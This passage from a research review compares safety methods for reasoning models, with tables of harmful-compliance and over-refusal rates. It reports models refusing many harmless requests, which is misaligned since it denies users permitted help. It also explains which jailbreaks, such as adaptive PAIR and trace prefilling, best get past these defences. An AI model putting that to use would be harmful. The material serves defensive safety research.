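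The earlier experiments fit this account fairly well. SafeThink's phrase needed the word "safely" to work, so the topic seems to matter. But Thinking Intervention's cue worked without mentioning harm, perhaps because it resembles a well-known safety prompt.

### Training the token itself

The cue doesn't have to be a sentence, or even a word. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it takes as input. Yang and colleagues added a new token, SafeToken, to the vocabulary and trained its embedding directly, which let them search all possible embeddings, not just those of real words.

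They started from the embedding of "Safety" and placed the token at the very end of the input, where the first written token would otherwise go. They then trained it on 1,000 examples built in the same way as STAR-1's. The loss is the ordinary one for fine-tuning:

loss = −∑ᵢ log P(yᵢ | request, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here the y's are the tokens of the example trace and answer, and e is the new embedding. Only e changes during training. For R1-8B, e has 4,096 numbers, about one for every two million weights in the model. Training took 15 passes through the data for R1-8B and 20 for R1-7B, and finished within minutes on one GPU.

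Training adjusts the token's embedding to make a safe reasoning trace more likely, and leaves the model itself unchanged. An operator can remove the token to get the original model back, but to use it they have to feed the embedding into the model directly, because no typed text corresponds to it.

Placing the token before the prompt failed badly. Yang and colleagues trained a second version for that position, with the same data and settings.

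| Position of the token | R1-7B: StrongReject / AdvBench (%) | R1-8B: StrongReject / AdvBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No token | 49.2 / 50.3 | 37.3 / 35.0 |
| Before the prompt | 64.9 / 56.4 | 41.9 / 37.9 |
| After the prompt | 4.8 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 0.6 |

They take this as proof that the cue must act where the refusal signal drops. A token before the prompt is far from the first word the model writes and can influence it only through everything in between, so the model may still begin with "Okay" as usual.

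However, the early token made both models less safe than having no token, even though the token was trained on safe responses. This suggests that the training went wrong, perhaps because settings chosen for one position didn't suit the other. Text in front of a request can work, as In and colleagues' short instruction did on R1-8B. A fairer comparison would tune the training separately for each position and allow several tokens at the front.

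### What each method costs in refusals

The paper's main comparison includes the over-refusal test missing from the original SafePath paper. The table below leaves out its jailbreak results, where SafeToken generally does worse than trained SafePath and STAR-1. "Reasoning" is the average of MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA. The last column is again the number of right decisions on 100 StrongReject requests and 100 safe XSTest questions.

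| Model and method | StrongReject fulfilled (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Reasoning | Right out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-8B, unchanged | 37.4 | 5.2 | 53.7 | 157 |
| R1-8B, inserted sentence | 10.5 | 22.4 | 47.4 | 167 |
| R1-8B, trained SafePath | 2.6 | 74.8 | 46.5 | 123 |
| R1-8B, STAR-1 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 50.0 | 174 |
| R1-8B, SafeToken | 2.2 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 186 |
| R1-7B, unchanged | 49.2 | 13.2 | 59.0 | 138 |
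| R1-7B, inserted sentence | 24.6 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 137 |
| R1-7B, trained SafePath | 6.4 | 54.8 | 56.3 | 139 |
| R1-7B, STAR-1 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 54.5 | 158 |
| R1-7B, SafeToken | 4.8 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 158 |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 5.8 | 1.6 | 57.7 | 193 |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted sentence | 0.3 | 6.0 | 65.6 | 194 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained SafePath | 1.9 | 9.2 | 60.5 | 189 |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 57.7 | 155 |
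| Qwen3-8B, SafeToken | 0.0 | 11.2 | 57.4 | 189 |

The XSTest scores almost certainly measure only over-refusal, although the paper's description is ambiguous. In that description, DeepSeek-Chat judged whether a model wrongly refused harmless questions "or comply with harmful queries", which could mean that one score covers both kinds of error. But every published score is a multiple of 0.4%, as expected if each of the 250 safe questions counts once. A score based on all 450 questions would move in steps of about 0.22%. The unchanged R1 models would also score far worse than 5.2% and 13.2% if their answers to unsafe questions counted against them.

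On that reading, SafePath's sentence helps the R1 models much less than its safety figures suggest. The trained version of R1-8B fulfilled only 2.6% of harmful requests but refused 187 of the 250 safe questions, so it made fewer right decisions than the unchanged model. The inserted version refused 56 safe questions and made slightly more right decisions than the unchanged model. On R1-7B, neither version added more than one right decision to the total. The sentence made R1-7B more reluctant to answer without making it better at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

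Some of R1-8B's refusals may be loops like the one in Jeung and colleagues' jailbreak example. A judge would probably count a loop as a refusal, and a user would find it just as useless.

On Qwen3-8B the two versions have similar over-refusal rates, 6.0% for the inserted sentence and 9.2% for the trained one. This model already separated harmful from harmless requests well, so the sentence had little left to improve.

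SafeToken clearly has the best total on R1-8B. On R1-7B it ties with STAR-1, but the model still refused more than a third of the safe questions with SafeToken. Qwen3-8B refused 13 fewer safe questions with the plain inserted sentence than with SafeToken, and the sentence needed no training. The trained token therefore makes the most sense for a model with weak safety training.

The reasoning results are less clear. Each AIME problem changes the average by 1.1 points, and SafeToken's loss on R1-8B comes mostly from the model solving four fewer. The inserted sentence more clearly hurt R1-7B, which correctly answered about 24 fewer of GPQA's 198 questions. The Qwen3-8B results look unreliable because the model solved only 40.0% of the AIME problems before any intervention, while Lee and colleagues measured 67.5% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. A tight limit on output length could explain the low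 score, and would also favour any cue that shortens the trace.

### How hard the training pushes

The 74.8% over-refusal rate for trained SafePath comes from one training run, and another group got a very different figure. In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained SafePath into the same two 8B models with LoRA, which is lighter than the full fine-tuning that Yang and colleagues list. Both groups judged harm with Llama Guard, and Miao and colleagues judged over-refusal with GPT-4o. Each cell gives the rates before and after training.

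| Model and group | AdvBench fulfilled (%) | Harmless refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-8B, Yang and colleagues | 35.0 → 8.1 | 5.2 → 74.8 |
| R1-8B, Miao and colleagues | 35.2 → 14.6 | 4.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues | 1.2 → 1.4 | 1.6 → 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Miao and colleagues | 1.9 → 0.4 | 3.2 → 3.2 |

The two groups' starting points on R1-8B are nearly the same, so the different judges are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The lighter training kept most of the safety gain on plain requests while adding only a small fraction of the refusals on safe questions. The heavier training prevented about 34 more failures on AdvBench's 520 requests but caused 157 more refusals on XSTest's 250 safe questions.

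STAR-1 follows the same pattern. On R1-8B, Miao and colleagues measured 14.0% harmful compliance on AdvBench and 7.2% over-refusal after STAR-1 training, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.0% and 25.2%. Lee and colleagues' SafePath runs on small Qwen3 models are at the far end of the range and brought little safety gain. Over-refusal stayed within one percentage point of where it began, between 1.2% and 4.4%.

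The effect of training SafePath into a model can therefore range from almost nothing to refusal of most sensitive-sounding questions. Testing on XSTest during training, and stopping when over-refusal starts to rise, would be an easy precaution.

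## Trained and inserted methods compared on four newer models

Most of the results so far come from groups testing their own method, usually on the R1 models and with prompts and judges they chose. In June 2026, Ri and colleagues ran the same tests on nine methods, none of which they had developed, using four newer reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. No method lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any of the four models.

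### The prompts and the nine methods

The prompts are the same as in the comparison of thinking on and off. The harmful set has 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and serious crime. The 2,885 harmless requests come from three over-refusal tests (OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot).

Ri and colleagues chose these sets because the models still made many mistakes on them. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of XSTest's safe questions but 44.9% of this harmless set. Qwen3-8B fulfilled 11.9% of AdvBench's plain requests but 86.9% of this harmful set.

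Four classifiers voted on whether each answer refused or complied. This is a stricter standard than Llama Guard's, because an answer can comply with a request without containing anything dangerous. Ri and colleagues counted 85.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to WildJailbreak requests as compliant, while Mao and colleagues, using Llama Guard, found 41.4% harmful. Up to half of the compliant answers may therefore be of little use to an attacker.

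Three of the methods act while the model is running. Two are SafePath's inserted sentence and SafeRemind. The third is Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), which Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, designed for ordinary chat models. Every 32 tokens, the software pauses the model and asks it whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. It flags the text if

P("harmful" | question, text so far) > P("harmless" | question, text so far)

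When PSR flags the text, it goes back to the last checkpoint that passed and has the model try again from there. The question never stays in the text, so PSR influences the model only by discarding what the model wrote.

The six trained methods include STAR-1 and R1-Act. The other four are:

- SafeKey, which builds on STAR-1's data and also trains the model to predict the key sentence that turns a trace towards a safe answer.
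- ThinkSafe, which trains a model on refusals that it wrote itself.
- STAIR, which fine-tunes the model on 20,000 examples, then has it explore many lines of reasoning and trains it to prefer the better ones.
- RAPO, which uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request.

Ri and colleagues used each method's published data and training settings without tuning them for the new models. This treats the methods equally but may disadvantage some of them, because the effect of training a model on SafePath's sentence depends heavily on how strong the training is.

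### What happened to the two error rates

Each cell gives the harmful-compliance rate, then the over-refusal rate, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged model | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| PSR | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| SafePath, inserted | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
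| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-Act | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

On Qwen3-8B, training reduces harmful compliance much more than inserting a cue does, but it also makes the model refuse far more harmless requests. Inserting SafePath's sentence lowers harmful compliance from 86.9% to 68.2% and raises over-refusal from 6.0% to 13.5%. After training with STAR-1, the model complies with 41.0% of harmful requests and refuses 45.5% of harmless ones.

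Olmo-3-7B-Think responded more strongly to the inserted methods. They cut its harmful compliance from 70.6% to between 30.7% and 38.0%, but raised its over-refusal from 21.2% to between 43.5% and 49.1%.

The inserted methods did worst on Phi-4-Reasoning. With any of the three, the model refused harmless requests slightly more often (about 71%) than harmful ones (about 67%).

### The price of each harmful answer avoided

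One way to compare methods is to divide the fall in harmful compliance by the rise in over-refusal. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, this ratio is the number of harmful answers avoided for each extra refusal of a harmless request. The table gives the ratio for Qwen3-8B. The table's last column, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests.

| Method | Harm avoided (points) | Refusals added (points) | Harm avoided per added refusal | d′ |
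| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged model | – | – | – | 0.43 |
| PSR | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.42 |
| SafeRemind | 6.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| SafePath, inserted | 18.7 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| STAR-1 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| SafeKey | 30.6 | 22.0 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| R1-Act | 29.9 | 31.8 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| ThinkSafe | 56.0 | 38.6 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| RAPO | 52.2 | 29.0 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| STAIR | 33.1 | 39.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

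Qwen3-8B answers 86.9% of harmful requests and 94.0% of harmless ones, so making it refuse at random would avoid about 0.9 harmful answers for each additional harmless request refused (86.9 / 94.0). R1-Act and STAIR did no better than random refusal.

The ratio describes only these results. A method that adds few refusals tends to look efficient, because the first extra refusals usually fall on the most obviously harmful requests. SafePath's sentence has the best ratio in the table but still leaves more than two-thirds of the harmful requests fulfilled, and a stronger version might not keep that ratio. The ratio also depends on the prompts. Ordinary users rarely send harmless requests that look as suspicious as the ones in this test, so a method would cause fewer needless refusals per hundred requests in real use, but harmless requests would also far outnumber harmful ones.

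The d′ column comes from signal detection theory, which separates a general reluctance to answer from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of the same width for both kinds of request, lowering the threshold increases refusals of both but leaves d′ unchanged. A d′ of zero means that the model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

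Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly shift models towards refusal without improving the trade-off. On Qwen3-8B, SafeKey fits this description very closely, with many more refusals and the same d′, and STAR-1 fits it fairly closely. But RAPO nearly doubled d′, and SafePath's sentence and ThinkSafe also raised it, so these three methods improved the model's decisions if the bell-curve assumption holds.

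The disagreement arises because Ri and colleagues require a method to lower both error rates. That is very hard to do on Qwen3-8B, which refused only 6.0% of the harmless requests to begin with. A method that stopped half of the harmful answers but refused two more of every hundred harmless requests would fail this standard, though most developers would welcome it.

However, the improvement does not carry over reliably. On Olmo, RAPO cut harmful compliance to 17.7%, with over-refusal at 49.9%, and raised d′ from 0.26 to 0.93. On Phi and GPT-OSS-20B, it increased both error rates. Its developers built it around Qwen3's output format, so Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for those two models, and the adaptation may have caused the worse results. ThinkSafe raised d′ slightly on both models.

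Training on prompts similar to the test requests may also explain part of the gains. WildJailbreak supplies 80% of the harmful test requests. RAPO's reinforcement learning includes 300 prompts from WildJailbreak's training set, and ThinkSafe's prompts come from SafeChain, which also draws on WildJailbreak. SafePath's inserted sentence involves no training, so this can't explain its gain on Qwen3-8B.

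### Safety training that made models less safe

STAR-1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% and cut its over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%. SafeKey, which builds on the same data, had nearly the same effect. This seems surprising because every STAR-1 example shows a safe response to a harmful request.

The most likely explanation is that the training damaged safety behaviour the model already had. Earlier research found that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and Lee and colleagues cite this as a motive for their own method. An R1 model has little safety behaviour to damage, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was the safest of the four models before training.

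The number of weights that training changes and the source of the training text both seem to matter. STAR-1 and SafeKey retrain all the weights on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and each raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance by about 45 points. R1-Act also uses R1's text but trains only small LoRA matrices, and it raised harmful compliance by 28.1 points. RAPO retrains all the weights, largely on the model's own text, and raised it by 17.5 points. ThinkSafe and STAIR use LoRA and rely mainly on the model's own text, and neither raised it. The six methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that either factor matters. An easy test would be to train GPT-OSS-20B on safe traces it wrote itself for STAR-1's prompts.

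R1-Act raised harmful compliance on three of the four models and over-refusal on all four. It did much better when In and colleagues tested it themselves. On R1-32B, the same format (in its later AltTrain version) avoided about seven harmful answers for each harmless XSTest question it made the model refuse. Those tests used a model that complied with most plain harmful requests, so many of its harmful answers were easy to prevent.

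The disguised requests may also expose a weakness in the format. If a disguise leads the model to write "not harmful", the format steers it towards continuing as R1 would, and R1 is less safe. Counting the verdicts the trained models wrote on the requests they fulfilled would show whether this happened.

### How closely the tested versions match the originals

Phan and colleagues reported that PSR cut the success rate of attacks from 77.5% to 5.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Ri and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, however, PSR did not change harmful compliance.

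The two results are hard to compare because PSR was applied to different text. Phan and colleagues applied it to the answers of chat models, where the harmful content appears. Ri and colleagues applied it only inside the trace, with at most four rounds of checking per prompt. If the four rounds are spaced as usual, they end after 128 tokens, when the trace often contains little more than a restatement of the request. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how PSR would perform on Qwen3-8B's answers.

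The version of SafeRemind tested here also differs from the original. It detects a sudden drop in uncertainty relative to the last ten tokens instead of using a fixed threshold. It also replaces Kim and colleagues' long reminder with a much milder one, inserted up to three times: "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?" The results are therefore better evidence about short safety questions in general than about SafeRemind as originally designed.

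SafePath's inserted sentence needs no such adaptation, so its results are the most trustworthy of the three. They also agree with Yang and colleagues' finding that the sentence only slightly increases over-refusal on Qwen3-8B. The increase was 4.4 points on XSTest in their study and 7.5 points on the harder prompts used here.

### ThinkSafe in its developers' tests

Lee and colleagues start from the idea that safety data should stay close to what the model would write anyway. Let p be the model's probabilities for its possible responses to a request, and α the total probability of the safe ones. Let p⁺ be the same probabilities with the unsafe responses removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one. For any other set of probabilities r that covers only safe responses,

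KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. The term −log α does not depend on r, and the last term is zero only when r equals p⁺. So the safe training target that changes the model least is the model's own safe responses.

In practice, a model that nearly always complies gives few safe responses to collect. ThinkSafe gets around this in four steps:

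1. Put an instruction in front of each harmful request, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. Collect the model's traces and answers to these, and to harmless requests without the instruction.
3. Discard any response that a guard model classifies as unsafe.
4. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on what remains.

The instruction changes which safe responses the model tends to write, so the target is no longer exactly p⁺. But the instruction is necessary. When Lee and colleagues collected responses without it, keeping only requests for which all five responses were safe, Qwen3-8B ended up no safer than before, probably because this procedure selects requests the model already handled well.

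Reasoning performance also depends on keeping the reasoning traces in the refusals. When Lee and colleagues removed these but kept the traces for harmless requests, Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell from 77.2 to 57.8. Zhang and colleagues' empty traces did similar damage to Qwen3-14B.

The table sets their results for Qwen3-8B beside those of Ri and colleagues.

| Test | Before ThinkSafe (%) | After ThinkSafe (%) |
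| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee: harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 38.4 | 7.4 |
| Lee: harmful answers, HarmBench | 35.1 | 9.1 |
| Lee: harmless refused, XSTest | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Ri: harmful requests fulfilled | 86.9 | 30.9 |
| Ri: harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 44.6 |

The two groups agree that ThinkSafe makes Qwen3-8B much safer, but they got very different results for how often the model then refuses harmless requests. In Lee and colleagues' test, it refused 3 of XSTest's 250 safe questions, compared with 1 without ThinkSafe. In the other group's test, it refused almost half of the harmless requests.

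The difficulty of the harmless prompts probably accounts for much of this. XSTest's questions are short, and Qwen3-8B answers nearly all of them, so a model can become much more cautious before its score changes. Ri and colleagues' version of ThinkSafe also differs from the original. They attached LoRA matrices to all of Qwen3-8B's linear layers, while Lee and colleagues used only two parts of the attention layers. They also added a loss term that keeps the model close to its original probabilities, but they trained for one pass through the data instead of three. Running their trained model on XSTest would show how much of the gap is due to the prompts.

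ThinkSafe is weaker on the R1 models. It cut R1-8B's StrongReject harm from 54.0% to 26.5%, while STAR-1 cut it to 3.5% in the same tests. A model with weak safety training can teach itself less, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model already being able to recognise harm. However, R1-8B over-refused more often with STAR-1, at 12.0% compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe, and had a lower reasoning average.

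When Lee and colleagues trained SafePath's sentence into Qwen3-8B with the original 400 examples, the model's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak stayed at about 39%. The rate fell to 20.0%, with over-refusal at 2.0%, when they used ThinkSafe's much larger set of prompts. This helps to explain why the sentence had so little effect in their earlier runs, where the model had evidently learned too little. Even so, ThinkSafe's full refusals worked much better than the sentence alone.

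### Whether the trace changes the decision

Ri and colleagues argue that the trade-off arises because the models do little real deliberation about safety, so a cue or a new training format has little to improve. Their evidence includes two findings described earlier. A classifier can usually predict a refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, and answers seldom change much after the first fifth of the trace.

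They also measured how far apart the internal states of the two outcomes are at each position t:

J(t) = (squared distance between the average "refuse" and "comply" states) / (spread within the two groups)

J is high at the first token, falls through the middle of the trace and rises again at the end. The pattern appeared in all four models and in five others, including R1-8B and Qwen3-32B. This suggests that the model's leaning is clearest before it starts to reason. The dip is harder to interpret because traces at the same position can be about different things, which would increase the spread even if the leaning stayed the same.

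The outcome can be predictable without being fixed. The classifier may be detecting how dangerous the request looks, which would predict the answer without reflecting a decision by the model. Interventions at the start can also overturn the prediction. SafePath's sentence changed Olmo's harmful compliance by 40 points, and forcing a single different first word changed many of the R1 models' answers. The evidence shows that these models rarely change course without intervention, but it doesn't show that they can't.

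Most of the swings in the traces made no significant difference to the answer. About three-quarters of them occurred when the model was already at least 95% certain to refuse or to comply. For the rest, the significance test could miss a moderate effect. With 100 answers sampled on each side of a swing, a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would not count as significant.

Some swings may be labelling errors, because the three language models that labelled the sentences all agreed on only 64.4% of them. Taking the majority label removes many errors, but any false swings that remain would have no effect on the answer, so the traces would seem to have less influence on the answer than they do.

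If inserted cues worked by making models deliberate, traces with a cue should contain more swings that matter. The table shows the average number of these swings per trace with and without SafePath's sentence.

| Model | All swings: without → with | Swings that changed the answer rate: without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 → 0.72 | 0.10 → 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.03 |
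| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

Both counts fell on every model. Across the three inserted methods, 22 of the 24 counts fell. This is good evidence that the cues don't start a debate in the trace. The results fit a simpler explanation, that the cue pushes the model towards refusal at the start and leaves it with less to waver about. Shorter traces could also contribute, since a quick refusal has fewer sentences in which to swing and the counts are not adjusted for length.

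With the sentence inserted, Phi refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Its early decisions were clearly poor, so having fewer swings could be a loss.

After training with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own traces, the first token still predicted the outcome as well as before, and both kinds of swing became rarer. Training with STAR-1 or SafeKey made the outcome harder to predict from the first token and reduced the total number of swings, but left most of those that mattered. The decision may have moved later into the trace. If so, the decisions did not improve, since STAR-1 and SafeKey also damaged GPT-OSS-20B the most.

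All four models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model might make better use of its trace. The nine methods also leave out some promising kinds of training. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes one, TARS, which applies reinforcement learning to harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts and includes a reward that directly discourages over-refusal, the error that most of the nine methods increased. But Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that using reinforcement learning to make a model reason before it answers eases the trade-off without removing the underlying problem.

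## Which gains survive adversarial prompting

Safety gains on plain requests usually shrink under adversarial prompting. For example, inserting SafePath's sentence lowers R1-8B's harmful-compliance rate by 72% on StrongReject's plain requests but by only 41% on WildJailbreak's disguised ones. How much of a gain survives depends largely on what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker controls | Attacks |
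| --- | --- |
| A fixed prompt, written in advance | WildJailbreak, DAN, JailbreakTrigger, JailbreakChat, PAP, many-shot, translation |
| A prompt optimised against the model | PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM, GCG |
| Several turns of conversation | Crescendo |
| The trace itself | Prefilling, replacing the whole trace, repeated resets |

PAIR can be run as an adaptive attack, which improves its prompts using the target's replies, or as a fixed one, which reuses prompts optimised against another model. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran both versions against chat models they had trained to resist jailbreaks. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of requests when the prompts had been optimised against GPT-4o-mini, and to 30.4% when they were optimised against the defended model itself. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 15.7% and 28.1%. Testing a defence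 only on reused prompts can therefore understate its rate of unsafe answers under adaptive attack by a factor of roughly two or three.

### The September 2026 comparison

Yang and colleagues tested the main trained and inserted methods on the same three models. Each cell lists the harmful-compliance rates on StrongReject, on WildJailbreak and under GCG, in that order.

| Method | R1-8B (%) | R1-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
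| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged model | 37.3 / 50.8 / 62.0 | 49.2 / 52.7 / 64.5 | 5.8 / 39.8 / 43.5 |
| SafeChain | 33.6 / 37.3 / 43.5 | 41.2 / 39.5 / 51.3 | 38.3 / 40.1 / 54.5 |
| SafePath, inserted | 10.5 / 29.8 / 25.3 | 24.6 / 35.8 / 18.8 | 0.3 / 18.4 / 11.0 |
| SafeToken | 2.2 / 23.2 / 25.3 | 4.8 / 24.9 / 16.0 | 0.0 / 16.4 / 8.3 |
| SafePath, trained | 2.6 / 0.8 / 6.5 | 6.4 / 17.6 / 13.0 | 1.9 / 14.7 / 6.8 |
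| STAR-1 | 0.3 / 7.8 / 3.8 | 0.2 / 15.1 / 10.8 | 0.0 / 5.5 / 3.4 |

On all three models, trained SafePath and STAR-1 hold up better under both attacks than the inserted sentence and SafeToken do. This difference doesn't show up on plain requests. On R1-8B, SafeToken does about as well as trained SafePath on StrongReject (2.2% and 2.6%, respectively), but on WildJailbreak SafeToken lets through 23.2% and trained SafePath 0.8%.

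The training data is unlikely to explain why SafeToken does worse than STAR-1, because Yang and colleagues built SafeToken's examples in the same way as STAR-1's. They suggest that, before the trace begins, a jailbreak affects whether the model detects that the request is harmful. SafeToken acts at the first token of the trace, so it can only help if the model has already detected the harm.

The R1-7B results fit this explanation. The inserted sentence cut harmful compliance by 71% under GCG, which leaves the request undisguised, but by only 32% on WildJailbreak, which disguises it. Measuring the model's refusal strength while it reads a disguised request would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, refusal strength should already be weak at the last token of the prompt.

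Yang and colleagues do not say whether they ran GCG separately against each defended model. They cite a paper on universal suffixes, which work across many requests, so they may have reused existing suffixes. If so, their GCG results measure resistance to a fixed prompt, and an attacker who optimised against the defended model would probably do better.

### Training on the test's own disguises

The trained version of SafePath's 0.8% on WildJailbreak is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because SafePath's harmful training prompts come from the same dataset. WildJailbreak keeps its training and test prompts separate, but both use the same kinds of disguise. AltTrain has this overlap too, since it takes its requests from SafeChain, which draws on WildJailbreak.

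However, exposure to these prompts does little by itself, and the responses the model learns to write evidently matter more. Training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples lowered R1-8B's WildJailbreak rate only to 37.3% and left Qwen3-8B's unchanged.

The overlap also doesn't explain why SafePath did so much better on R1-8B than on R1-7B. The original recipe uses 400 WildJailbreak prompts for R1-7B and only 40 for R1-8B, yet R1-7B still fulfilled 17.6% of the test requests. A more likely reason is that the trained R1-8B had become reluctant to answer almost anything sensitive, as it refused three-quarters of XSTest's safe questions.

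Yang and colleagues also added SafeToken to models already trained with SafePath or STAR-1. With SafePath, this lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 17.6% to 13.2% on R1-7B and from 14.7% to 9.1% on Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 0.8% to 11.3% on R1-8B. The two methods may interfere with each other because SafeToken occupies the position where the trained model would start its safety sentence. With STAR-1, no rate changed by more than about three percentage points. Over-refusal results for the combinations would show whether R1-8B lost some protection against harmful prompts or only became less likely to refuse in general.

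### Four measurements of STAR-1

Four groups have tested STAR-1 on R1-8B with WildJailbreak prompts, and their results differ widely. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of these results and also presents its own method, discussed below.

| Group | Before (%) | After STAR-1 (%) | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
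| Yang and colleagues | 50.8 | 7.8 | 85% |
| Peng and colleagues | 75.6 | 24.5 | 68% |
| In and colleagues | 90.8 | 42.0 | 54% |
| Miao and colleagues | 49.9 | 39.2 | 22% |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of harm. The starting rate is much higher for In and colleagues because they count any compliance as harmful. But Yang's and Miao's groups, which disagree most, both judge harm with Llama Guard, and their starting rates are within a percentage point of each other. The most obvious difference between them is again Miao and colleagues' lighter training. SafePath shows a similar gap on R1-8B, with 0.8% in Yang's tests and 16.7% in Miao's.

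As with plain requests, the extra protection came with more refusals of safe questions. So STAR-1 can resist WildJailbreak or barely resist it, depending on how intensive the training was. In and colleagues tested the weights that STAR-1's developers released, so their 42.0% is the best guide to the published model, although their judge is strict.

### SafePath under five attacks

Jeung and colleagues tested only the trained version of SafePath against jailbreaks. Each cell gives the success rate before and after training.

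| Attack | What the attacker controls | R1-7B (%) | R1-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAN | Fixed prompt | 79.0 → 8.3 | 82.7 → 5.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | Fixed prompt | 45.0 → 3.0 | 50.8 → 2.0 |
| Translation into nine languages | Fixed prompt | 9.0 → 4.7 | 16.4 → 1.2 |
| PAIR | Optimised prompt | 66.3 → 27.5 | 95.0 → 26.3 |
| Prefilling | Trace | 26.2 → 18.6 | 18.1 → 8.6 |

Less of the gain from training survives when the attacker controls more. On R1-8B, training removed at least 92% of successful attacks with fixed prompts, 72% with PAIR and 52% with prefilling. R1-7B follows the same order except for translation, where it had few failures before training.

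Jeung and colleagues ran PAIR for up to three rounds on each of 80 requests, and SafePath reduced its successes on R1-8B from 76 requests to 21. The other defences in their comparison, DirectRefusal, SafeChain and three methods designed for chat models, all left PAIR with a success rate between 88% and 94%. They still list PAIR's success rate of more than 25% against SafePath as a limitation. In the small study by Zhang and colleagues, also with three rounds, PAIR had no successes in 50 requests against R1-7B trained on checklist-style traces.

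### AltTrain on harder prompts

AltTrain and STAR-1 perform similarly on plain requests to R1-7B, but AltTrain does clearly better on disguised ones. Each table cell lists the rates for the untrained model, STAR-1 and AltTrain, in that order.

| Model | WildJailbreak (%) | PAIR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B | 91.6 / 52.4 / 36.8 | 96.9 / 42.2 / 23.4 |
| R1-8B | 90.8 / 42.0 / 21.2 | 98.4 / 32.8 / 4.7 |
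| R1-14B | 90.8 / 47.6 / 26.0 | 95.3 / 37.5 / 10.9 |
| R1-32B | 91.6 / 52.3 / 13.2 | 100 / 46.3 / 6.3 |

(The paper prints 0 for the untrained R1-32B under PAIR, but the average in the same row works only if the true figure is 100.)

Part of AltTrain's lead may again come from the judge, which favours its abrupt refusals. The PAIR figures also look better than Jeung and colleagues' result for SafePath, but they are probably not comparable, because In and colleagues seem to have reused finished prompts. They list PAIR as a set of 64 examples alongside their other test sets.

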